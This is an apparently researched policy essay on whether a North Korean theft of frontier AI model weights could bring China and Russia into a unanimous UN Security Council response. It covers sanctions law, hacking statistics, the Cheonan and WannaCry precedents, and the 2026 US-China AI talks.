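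A smuggler who deceives customs does not automatically put his own government in breach. The resolution requires states to "prohibit" the trade, so compliance depends on whether the government had a law against it and made a serious effort to enforce it. China could admit that a Chinese company had sold the chips and still say it had met its obligations, provided it prosecuted the company.

Paragraph 5 of resolution 2397 forbids North Korea to buy refined oil above the cap and forbids others to sell it. Paragraph 7, which covers machinery, applies only to suppliers. The resolutions therefore give little basis for accusing North Korea itself of a violation if it steals AI models or buys chips, the two acts that would matter most to the United States. The case against countries that helped it would be stronger.

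### Why resolution 1540 does not help

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) covers weapons technology and binds every state, so it might seem a better fit. Chatham House lists three major obligations under it. States may not support non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. They must pass and enforce laws against such attempts, and they must control related materials and technology on their territory. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) describes the resolution as a response to the danger that terrorists would acquire these weapons.

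The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". An RGB officer who steals weights on orders from Pyongyang is acting for a state. If that authority were not "lawful" because the theft served a weapons programme the Council has banned, every government employee in a banned programme would become a non-state actor, and the distinction would lose its purpose. Russia also relied on the ordinary meaning when it objected to a reference to resolution 1540 in August 2017.

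The duty to control technology is wider, since it does not mention non-state actors. It covers technology that could be used to develop the weapons and that appears in international control arrangements or on a national control list. If the United States put frontier model weights on its list because they could be used this way, resolution 1540 could require it to secure them. That duty would apply to the United States as the victim of the theft and would not strengthen the case against North Korea.

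### The cyber paragraphs of the 2022 draft

The Council came closest to adopting rules on North Korean hacking in May 2022. Paragraphs 20 to 22 of the American draft resolution dealt with computer services and cyberattacks, and its second annex would have put the RGB hackers known as the Lazarus Group on the sanctions list.

Paragraph 20 would have obliged states to stop their citizens and companies from buying computer services from North Korea. The existing order to send workers home applies to North Koreans who earn income in another state's jurisdiction. It is harder to apply to a programmer in Pyongyang who works remotely for a foreign company under a false name. Paragraph 20 would have covered both cases. It is also relevant to AI theft, because a laboratory might hire such a programmer and give him access to its network. The MSMT found in 2025 that North Korean IT workers were also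 hacking, and it advised companies not to give remote IT workers access to proprietary information.

Paragraph 21 was weaker. It expressed "deep concern" about North Korean hacking that evaded sanctions or helped the nuclear and missile programmes. It called upon states, without obliging them, to stop North Korea from using their territory for such attacks, for example by sending hackers home or closing businesses linked to them.

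In paragraph 22 of the draft, the Council would have ordered North Korea to "immediately halt" its break-ins to UN computer systems, including those that held the Panel of Experts' unpublished work. For all other targets, the Council would only have called on North Korea to follow the voluntary norms of state behaviour in cyberspace that the General Assembly had affirmed. Even if adopted, the draft would not have expressly forbidden North Korea to hack a bank or an AI laboratory.

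Listing Lazarus would have added little to the existing sanctions, because the draft describes the group as subordinate to the RGB, and the freeze on the RGB's agents already covered it. A separate entry would still have helped banks and companies, because it gave eleven aliases, including Hidden Cobra and Guardians of Peace, and described the group's methods. According to Security Council Report, investigators had linked the group to the theft of more than $600 million from Ronin, a cryptocurrency network behind an online game. The theft took place on 23 March 2022, the day before the ICBM launch that prompted the draft.

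The draft entry said that the group had attacked Russian as well as Western interests. It said that in 2020 Lazarus hackers had targeted German and Russian defence companies and Russian energy and information technology firms, in a campaign known as ThreatNeedle. It also mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure in India, a South African freight company and a Japanese government institution. The MSMT later reported that another RGB group, Konni, had been spying mainly on Russian officials and others connected with Russian foreign policy since at least 2012. The United States wrote the draft and belongs to the MSMT, so the two claims are not fully independent.

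Security Council Report understood that the language on hacking had strong support among members. Members added the reference to the General Assembly's norms and made clear that sending hackers home and closing businesses were only examples of what states could do. After the vote, Brazil's ambassador praised the cyber measures as innovative. But China and Russia did not discuss the American text in the negotiations, so the reported support is evidence of the other thirteen members' views.

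The vetoes do not show whether China and Russia objected to these paragraphs in particular, because members vote on a resolution as a whole and the two governments opposed any new sanctions. Neither Zhang Jun nor Vassily Nebenzia mentioned hacking when he explained his vote, and Nebenzia did not comment on the alleged attacks on Russian companies. Their silence does not imply approval, since the two governments might have opposed paragraph 20 if they had negotiated. It would have restricted business in China and Russia, where many of the IT workers live.

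In the Council's general debates on cyber threats, Russia and China have talked more about how to make rules than about North Korea. At the open debate South Korea held in June 2024, Russia argued that the subject belonged in the General Assembly's working group, where every UN member could take part. China warned against an arms race in cyberspace. Russia's argument is about general rules for all states, so it would apply less easily to a measure against North Korea, which the Council already sanctions.

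### How much North Korea has stolen

In its last full report, published in March 2024, shortly before its mandate ended, the Panel of Experts said it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023. It valued the attacks at about $3 billion, an average of some $430 million a year. The MSMT's figures for the following years are much higher.

| Period | Amount stolen | Source and method |
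|---|---|---|
| 2017–2023 | About $3 billion | Panel: 58 suspected attacks under investigation |
| 2024 | At least $1.19 billion | MSMT: only thefts its members attribute to North Korea with a high degree of certainty |
| January–September 2025 | At least $1.65 billion | MSMT; $1.4 billion came from one theft, from the exchange Bybit in February |
| All of 2025 | More than $2 billion | United States: the MSMT figure plus about $400 million |

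The American update comes from Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). Looser counting is unlikely to explain the rise from the Panel's annual average, because the Panel included suspected attacks while the MSMT left out doubtful cases. Higher cryptocurrency prices may explain part of the rise. The 2025 total also depends heavily on the Bybit theft, without which the MSMT would have counted only about $250 million in the first nine months of the year.

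Even so, the $2 billion is at least two and a half times what the MSMT estimates North Korea earned from all its workers abroad in 2025. It is also about three quarters of the country's exports in 2016, before the heaviest trade sanctions. The figures measure what the hackers took, and North Korea keeps less after paying the people who launder the money.

The MSMT drew on its member governments, public sources and companies such as Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) called the resulting report one of the most comprehensive overviews of North Korea's cyber activities. Anyone can follow many of the stolen coins, because most cryptocurrency transactions are public. The evidence that North Korea took them is harder to check, because much of it comes from unpublished intelligence.

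The report also describes thefts of technical secrets, which are more like the theft of an AI model. North Korean units break into defence companies, often to take designs that could help the missile and nuclear programmes. As when model weights are stolen, North Korea gains a copy and the company keeps the original. The MSMT calls the weapons programmes that use this information unlawful, but the Council has never expressly banned stealing it.

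The law is much clearer on what happens to stolen money, and the main problem there is enforcement. The MSMT found that North Korea had used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money from hacking or IT work, and that a broker in Russia had cashed out at least $60 million in cryptocurrency, including some of the Bybit money. In 2024 one of its member governments gave China the passport details, addresses and bank records of Yu Pu Ung, a North Korean in Shenyang who worked for a bank on the UN sanctions list. He had handled nearly $4 million in payments for North Koreans in late 2023. According to the MSMT, he was still moving money from Shenyang in early 2025.

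## Could a North Korean theft of AI model weights bring the Council to a unanimous vote again?

By early December 2026, no government or company had publicly accused North Korea of stealing the weights of a frontier AI model. A theft could still have happened, since a laboratory might miss it or prefer to keep quiet about it. But the Security Council has no case to discuss, so any forecast of its vote has to start from how it has treated North Korea's other acts.

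North Korea's hackers can get into technology companies. Some work at Western firms and send their salaries home, according to *North Korea accounts for almost half of all attacks against tech industry* (Collins, 2026). In late October 2026, thieves took more than $6 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the FBI blamed North Korea and that security experts believed the hackers had used AI to research their targets and trick people. The theft was worth about three times what North Korea stole in all of 2025, by the American count. Hackers who can rob a company of that size might also get into an AI laboratory, though they would have to move a very large file out without setting off an alarm.

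### How North Korean hackers use AI

The most detailed public evidence comes from Genians, a South Korean cybersecurity firm. AsiaOne's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026) reports that the firm spent months studying logs from servers run by Kimsuky, a hacking group under the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB), and that the findings became public on 10 August 2026.

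The hackers had installed Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs that let people run AI models on their own machines. The programs work with models that developers such as Meta, Google and Alibaba give away. When a model runs locally, no outside company sees the questions. The hackers had set up GPT4All to answer questions using a collection of documents, which would help a spy agency sort through stolen files. They had also collected software for turning recorded speech into text and building AI into their own programs.

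They still used commercial services, though. One hacker wrote a question in Korean about how to switch off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus software, put it through Google Translate and pasted the English into ChatGPT.

Genians found no sign that the group was training models, such as large sets of training data or the files that training produces. The hackers had saved Korean blog posts with titles such as "A Complete Guide to Getting Started", and the firm concluded that they were still learning how to fit existing models into their attacks.

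These findings come from one group's servers, and other North Korean units may be further ahead. Still, they suggest why a theft would be attractive, since hackers who cannot build a strong model have more to gain from stealing one than a government that can. But a frontier model needs far more hardware than the free models that run on an ordinary server. People who are still reading beginners' guides would also struggle to improve a stolen model once it became outdated.

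### A theft and a nuclear test compared

The Council passed a resolution after each of North Korea's six nuclear tests, but the case for one would be much harder to make after a theft of model weights.

| | Nuclear test | Theft of model weights |
|---|---|---|
| How other governments find out | Seismic stations around the world record it within minutes | The victim notices, or an intelligence service learns of it, perhaps months later |
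| North Korea's own account | It announced all six tests | It would probably deny everything |
| Who can check the evidence | Any country with seismometers, including China and Russia | Mainly the victim and its government |
| Rule broken | An explicit demand that the Council has repeated since 2006 | At most the ban on "any other provocation" |
| What sanctions can still reach | Material and money for more weapons | Chips and computing power, but not the stolen file |

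North Korea's announcements have spared the Council any argument about who was responsible. But a thief who wants to use a stolen model undisturbed has no reason to announce the theft.

The Kimsuky investigation shows the kind of evidence that would replace the seismic record. Genians recognised an unusual way of disguising files from a 2024 campaign. It also reconstructed what the hackers had typed and found North Korean spellings, which the writer kept even after going back to correct other mistakes. One computer's manufacturer was listed as "Arirang", the name of a North Korean brand of tablets and phones. Together these clues are persuasive, but Genians cautioned that the Arirang entry was not conclusive on its own. Other clues pointed away from North Korea. The hackers used Chinese-language office software, and several of their malicious programs communicated with an address in South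 Korea. A government that wanted to doubt the finding could say that someone had imitated North Koreans.

The lack of a clear rule against such a theft makes this worse. When North Korea tests a weapon, China and Russia have to explain why they will not enforce a demand they voted for, but after a theft they could say that North Korea had broken no Council rule. They would have a fair argument under the resolutions' present wording.

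### The sinking of the Cheonan

The Council has already dealt with an attack that North Korea denied. On 26 March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship Cheonan and killed 46 sailors. Investigators from South Korea, Australia, Britain, Sweden and the United States recovered parts of a torpedo from the seabed and concluded that a North Korean submarine had fired it. Russia sent its own experts but did not publish their report, and China would not endorse the investigators' conclusion.

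The Council took until 9 July, 105 days after the sinking, to issue a presidential statement. In it, the Council condemned "the attack" and expressed deep concern in view of the investigators' finding that North Korea was responsible. It also noted North Korea's denial of any involvement. The Council itself blamed nobody and imposed no sanctions.

Torpedo parts and an inquiry by five countries were not enough for the Council to blame North Korea for sinking the Cheonan, so server logs held by an American company probably would not be enough either. The 46 deaths on the ship also put pressure on China to accept at least some statement, and a theft would involve no such deaths.

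But weak proof may not have been the real obstacle in 2010. China wanted to avoid a crisis on the peninsula, and North Korea's denial gave it a respectable reason to hold back. Detailed evidence about the North Korean banker in Shenyang does not seem to have made China stop him either. Stronger evidence of a theft would make it more embarrassing for China to refuse, but would not give it a reason to agree.

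### The argument that rivals can agree

The argument for a new unanimous vote starts from the great powers' interest in keeping the strongest models to themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes this interest by analogy with nuclear weapons. It argues that great powers can restrain one another because each can threaten to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects, and that they share an interest in keeping AI that could serve as a weapon away from "rogue actors", which include terrorist groups and "small pariah states". It therefore recommends that governments track AI chips much as they track uranium, and that model weights be protected from theft.

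North Korea fits the description of a pariah state better than almost any other country. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons despite their bitter rivalry, so rivalry between Washington and Beijing does not by itself rule out a similar arrangement for AI.

American and Chinese scholars make a related case in a collection from the Brookings Institution. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan argues that the United States and China make nearly all leading models and would both suffer if someone used one to attack power grids or banks. If only one country restricted its models, attackers would turn to the other's. He suggests common safety rules, shared information about attackers and an emergency line, which would help if a third party disguised an attack on one country as coming from the other.

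Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor who replied to Chan, says this should be easier than other arms control because neither government has to limit its own AI. They only have to keep the most dangerous abilities from others. He points out that in 2024 the two presidents agreed, despite their rivalry, that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Another Chinese contributor, Qi Haotian, thinks such cooperation works best when it is narrow and aimed at a specific danger. A Council measure about one stolen model would fit that description.

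However, the scholars in the Brookings collection, like most officials, are discussing private groups, which do not include North Korea's intelligence agency. In May 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that talks with China would seek to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Semafor. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, described the plan in the same terms. Bessent was still speaking of "non-state actors" in September, 828 News Now reported. Resolution 1540, on keeping weapons technology from terrorists, is also limited to non-state actors.

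China might resist widening the idea to include states. Zheng himself opposes "comprehensive technology denial regimes", and Qi warns that controls on AI should not widen the gap between rich and poor countries. China has presented itself as a partner to developing countries in AI, which would be hard to reconcile with a rule about which governments may have the best models. But China has voted since 2006 to deny North Korea technology that it allows other countries to have, and it could treat North Korea as a special case again without endorsing any wider principle.

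A resolution on AI could also avoid China's main objection of 2022, that sanctions hurt ordinary people. The most useful new measure would be a ban on renting computing power to North Korea, since the present rules do not clearly cover such rentals. The ban would not deprive anyone of food or fuel, and Chinese data centres would lose little business. It would also require no exchange of technical secrets. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), nontechnical cooperation is less likely than technical work to help China's own AI development.

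### The American-Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China spent much of 2026 setting up a dialogue on AI. In May, after a summit in Beijing, China's foreign ministry confirmed that they had agreed to hold one, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the White House announced that the dialogue would meet again by November and that there would be a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The White House also said that both governments had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), which confirms the dialogue and the channel, calls it artificial intelligence.

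In remarks the US Treasury released on 11 November, Bessent said the two governments would use the channel to alert each other promptly to serious incidents involving their own countries' models. They would also exchange advice on testing models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that he gave no starting date and did not explain how the alerts would work.

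Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. Trump told reporters they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. The Chinese account had one line about preventing security risks and keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent added that major military actions should not be left to AI. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, called this "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation".

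Analysts had expected little from the September summit. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted little agreement, while the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised against ruling agreement out. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complained that China had not publicly set out what it wanted from the dialogue and warned that rivalry might overshadow the talks.

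The channel could still be useful after a theft. North Korea having a copy of an American model would arguably count as a serious incident, and a private warning might reach Beijing before the two governments took public positions. But neither government has promised to act on a warning, and nothing published about the channel so far mentions the Security Council or North Korea.

Washington might also hesitate to use the channel for this, because telling China that a copy of a leading American model was on a North Korean server would show its main competitor where to look for one. Chinese intelligence might well prefer obtaining the copy to helping punish the theft. Because China could benefit from a stolen model in a way it did not from North Korea's bomb, the two countries share a weaker interest in keeping models from North Korea than in keeping nuclear weapons from it.

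### What could keep the Council divided

Russia is the biggest obstacle to a unanimous vote because it relies on North Korean arms and soldiers for its war in Ukraine, and a theft of model weights would not change that. Russia might even hope for a copy of the weights, since it has no AI developer near the frontier.

Russia has reason to fear better-equipped North Korean hackers, who have reportedly spied on its officials and attacked its defence companies. So far it has not complained about this in the Council. It might do so if an attack caused real damage in Russia, but a theft from a foreign laboratory would not cause such damage.

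China would have a different worry. If the Council declared that copying an American model threatened international peace, China might expect the United States to use the same language against Chinese companies. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models on an industrial scale through distillation, in which a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. China rejected the charge, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Chinese commentators already suspected that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race, Asia Times (2026) reported, and protecting intellectual property was due to be near the top of the agenda.

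Careful drafting could deal with much of this. Distillation uses only a model's answers, whereas stealing the weights requires someone to break in or misuse access. A resolution could name only North Korea and leave out commercial copying. China insisted on detailed wording in 2017, including an exemption for its own hydroelectric projects, and could do so again. But the drafters would have to avoid a general ban on breaking into laboratories. Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to spy on and sabotage each other's AI projects, and Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* argues that neither the United States nor China is likely to give up AI's military and intelligence uses.

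A sceptical ambassador could also ask why a theft matters when strong models are free. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, and the best of these open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. North Korea could wait and download a similar model instead of stealing one. The Council once took 82 days to respond to a nuclear test, and a delay that long would use up much of the advantage from a stolen model.

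However, the free models may not be a full substitute for a stolen one. According to Thorbecke, the Chinese developer Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model, Zhipu reviewed the security of its own before releasing the weights in stages, and Alibaba has kept its most powerful model closed. If developers hold back the abilities hackers want most, a stolen model could offer North Korea something it cannot download. This caution also makes it easier for China to support a rule, because voting to punish a theft would look inconsistent if Chinese companies gave everything away. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) describes the handling of open-weight models as an unusually promising subject for cooperation, provided neither side uses it for political advantage.

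The vetoes since 2022 are a bad sign for unanimity, but none of them concerned a new kind of threat. The United States could also offer China and Russia something in return for their votes, such as the regular review of the North Korea sanctions that both have requested. In 2017 it gave up most of a draft resolution to get China's vote.

The hardest condition to recreate would be the fear of what happens if the Council does nothing. In 2017 China had reason to think blocking sanctions might lead to war on its border. An AI theft could produce a similar fear if Washington threatened to destroy the computers running the stolen model. Hendrycks and colleagues include strikes on data centres among the measures states might take against a dangerous AI project, though they are discussing major powers' bids for dominance. Nikki Haley said she had used Trump's unpredictability in dealing with the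 Chinese ambassador in 2017, and Trump is president again.

The threat of force would be less convincing than it was in 2017, because bombing a data centre does not destroy copies of the model kept elsewhere. If North Korea ran the model on rented chips in China or Russia, an attack would mean war with a nuclear power, so nobody would believe the threat. A threat of American penalties on the Chinese companies that rented out the chips would be more credible. But in 2017 such penalties seem to have influenced the behaviour of Chinese banks more than China's votes.

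### Four possible cases

The results in the table are judgements, made by applying the conditions that seem to have decided the 2017 and 2022 votes to events that have not happened.

| Case | Would China and Russia accept that North Korea was responsible? | Would they see a risk in blocking action? | Likeliest result in the Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret theft from an American laboratory | Probably not in public | Only if Washington made serious threats | Nothing |
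| Theft from a Chinese laboratory | China would reach its own conclusion | Russia would risk offending China | Nothing, unless China asked for a new listing |
| Theft followed by an attack that harms several permanent members | Perhaps, if their own investigators agreed | Yes, if they expected more attacks | A statement that names no attacker |
| Attempt to sell the weights | More easily than in the other cases | Yes, if terrorists might buy them | A new listing of the seller's agents |

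A statement or a listing can be harder to get than a resolution, because both require consensus. If China and Russia disliked a resolution but did not want to be blamed for defeating it, they could abstain and let it pass by 13 votes to none. The resolution would be binding, but the vote would not be unanimous, as the 2017 sanctions votes were.

A secret theft from an American laboratory is the case least likely to produce a unanimous vote. The American government might learn of it from a source it could not reveal, and the company would not want to publicize its poor security. If they did go public, China could ask for evidence that Washington would not hand over, and Russia would have no reason to act against North Korea, which supplies it with shells. The Council might hold a meeting, but even the $6 billion taken from Binance has not led it to adopt sanctions, and stolen money funds weapons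 much more directly than a stolen model does.

If the victim were Chinese, China would have a direct reason to be angry and would not need to trust American evidence. Many Chinese models are free to download, so the hackers would have to steal a closed one, such as Alibaba's best. But China would have little need of the Council. It accounts for most of North Korea's trade, so it could slow deliveries at the border, expel hackers who work from Chinese cities and demand that North Korea stop, all without admitting the loss in public.

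But if China took the case to the Council, agreement would be more likely than in any of the other three. The United States would gladly support sanctions on North Korean hackers, and Russia would have to choose between its largest trading partner and an ally that had stolen from it. China would probably ask for something small, such as adding the hacking unit to the sanctions list. The RGB is already on that list, so this would have little practical effect, but it would be the Council's first joint decision of this kind in years.

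An attack that harmed several permanent members seems most likely to produce a resolution, but the Council did not impose sanctions over the nearest precedent, the WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017. WannaCry hit all five permanent members, disrupting British hospitals, the French carmaker Renault, the American delivery company FedEx, Russia's interior ministry, and Chinese petrol stations and universities. The United States formally blamed North Korea on 19 December 2017. Three days later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2397, the harshest of the sanctions. The resolution did not mention hacking, even though China and Russia were cooperating on North Korea more closely than they have since.

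An attack with a stolen frontier model might be far more destructive than WannaCry, which relied on a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. If it shut down banks or power supplies in China and Chinese investigators traced it to Pyongyang, Beijing might accept a resolution. In most versions of this scenario, however, the victims would disagree for months about who was responsible, and North Korea would deny involvement. The Council could then do as it did in 2010 and condemn the attack without saying who carried it out.

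An attempt to sell the weights would be easier to prove. A seller has to contact buyers, show them a sample and arrange payment. An intelligence officer posing as a buyer could obtain part of the file, and the laboratory could compare it with the original. A match would show beyond reasonable doubt that the weights were stolen, although investigators would still have to connect the seller to North Korea.

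American and Chinese officials say they want to prevent terrorists from buying such a model. Russian officials had a similar worry about North Korea's weapons technology in 2017. The committee could respond by adding the broker and any trading company involved to the sanctions list, which would not affect Russia's military supplies. Even this is uncertain, since the committee had left seven suspected smuggling ships off the list for months. If the buyer were a Russian or Chinese company, the most likely result would again be no action.

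### What governments could do without the Council

The United States and its allies could respond without a Council vote. The eleven states in the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) could publish what they knew about a theft, as they have done with other North Korean hacking. The United States could freeze the assets of the hackers' agents and penalise companies that rented computing power to them. It could not arrest hackers in Pyongyang, but foreign data-centre companies would risk losing access to American chips and dollars if they did business with North Korea.

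Controlling chips would probably matter more than punishing the thieves. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments monitor shipments, keep inventories and build features into chips that reveal their location. These measures would work even if nobody had detected the theft. They depend on the few countries that make or trade in advanced chips and require no Council decision, though smugglers could exploit any large trader that refused to take part. Governments could also try to sabotage the computers running the model, but they would risk retaliation and could not be sure they had found every copy.

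The laboratory would still have its own copy and would know what the stolen one could do. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in May that AI models had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. The laboratory could therefore use its copy to search for the flaws that North Korean hackers would look for, and warn software makers and banks in any country, including China and Russia. Because it would have more computing power than North Korea, it would probably find many of these flaws first if it learned of the theft soon enough.
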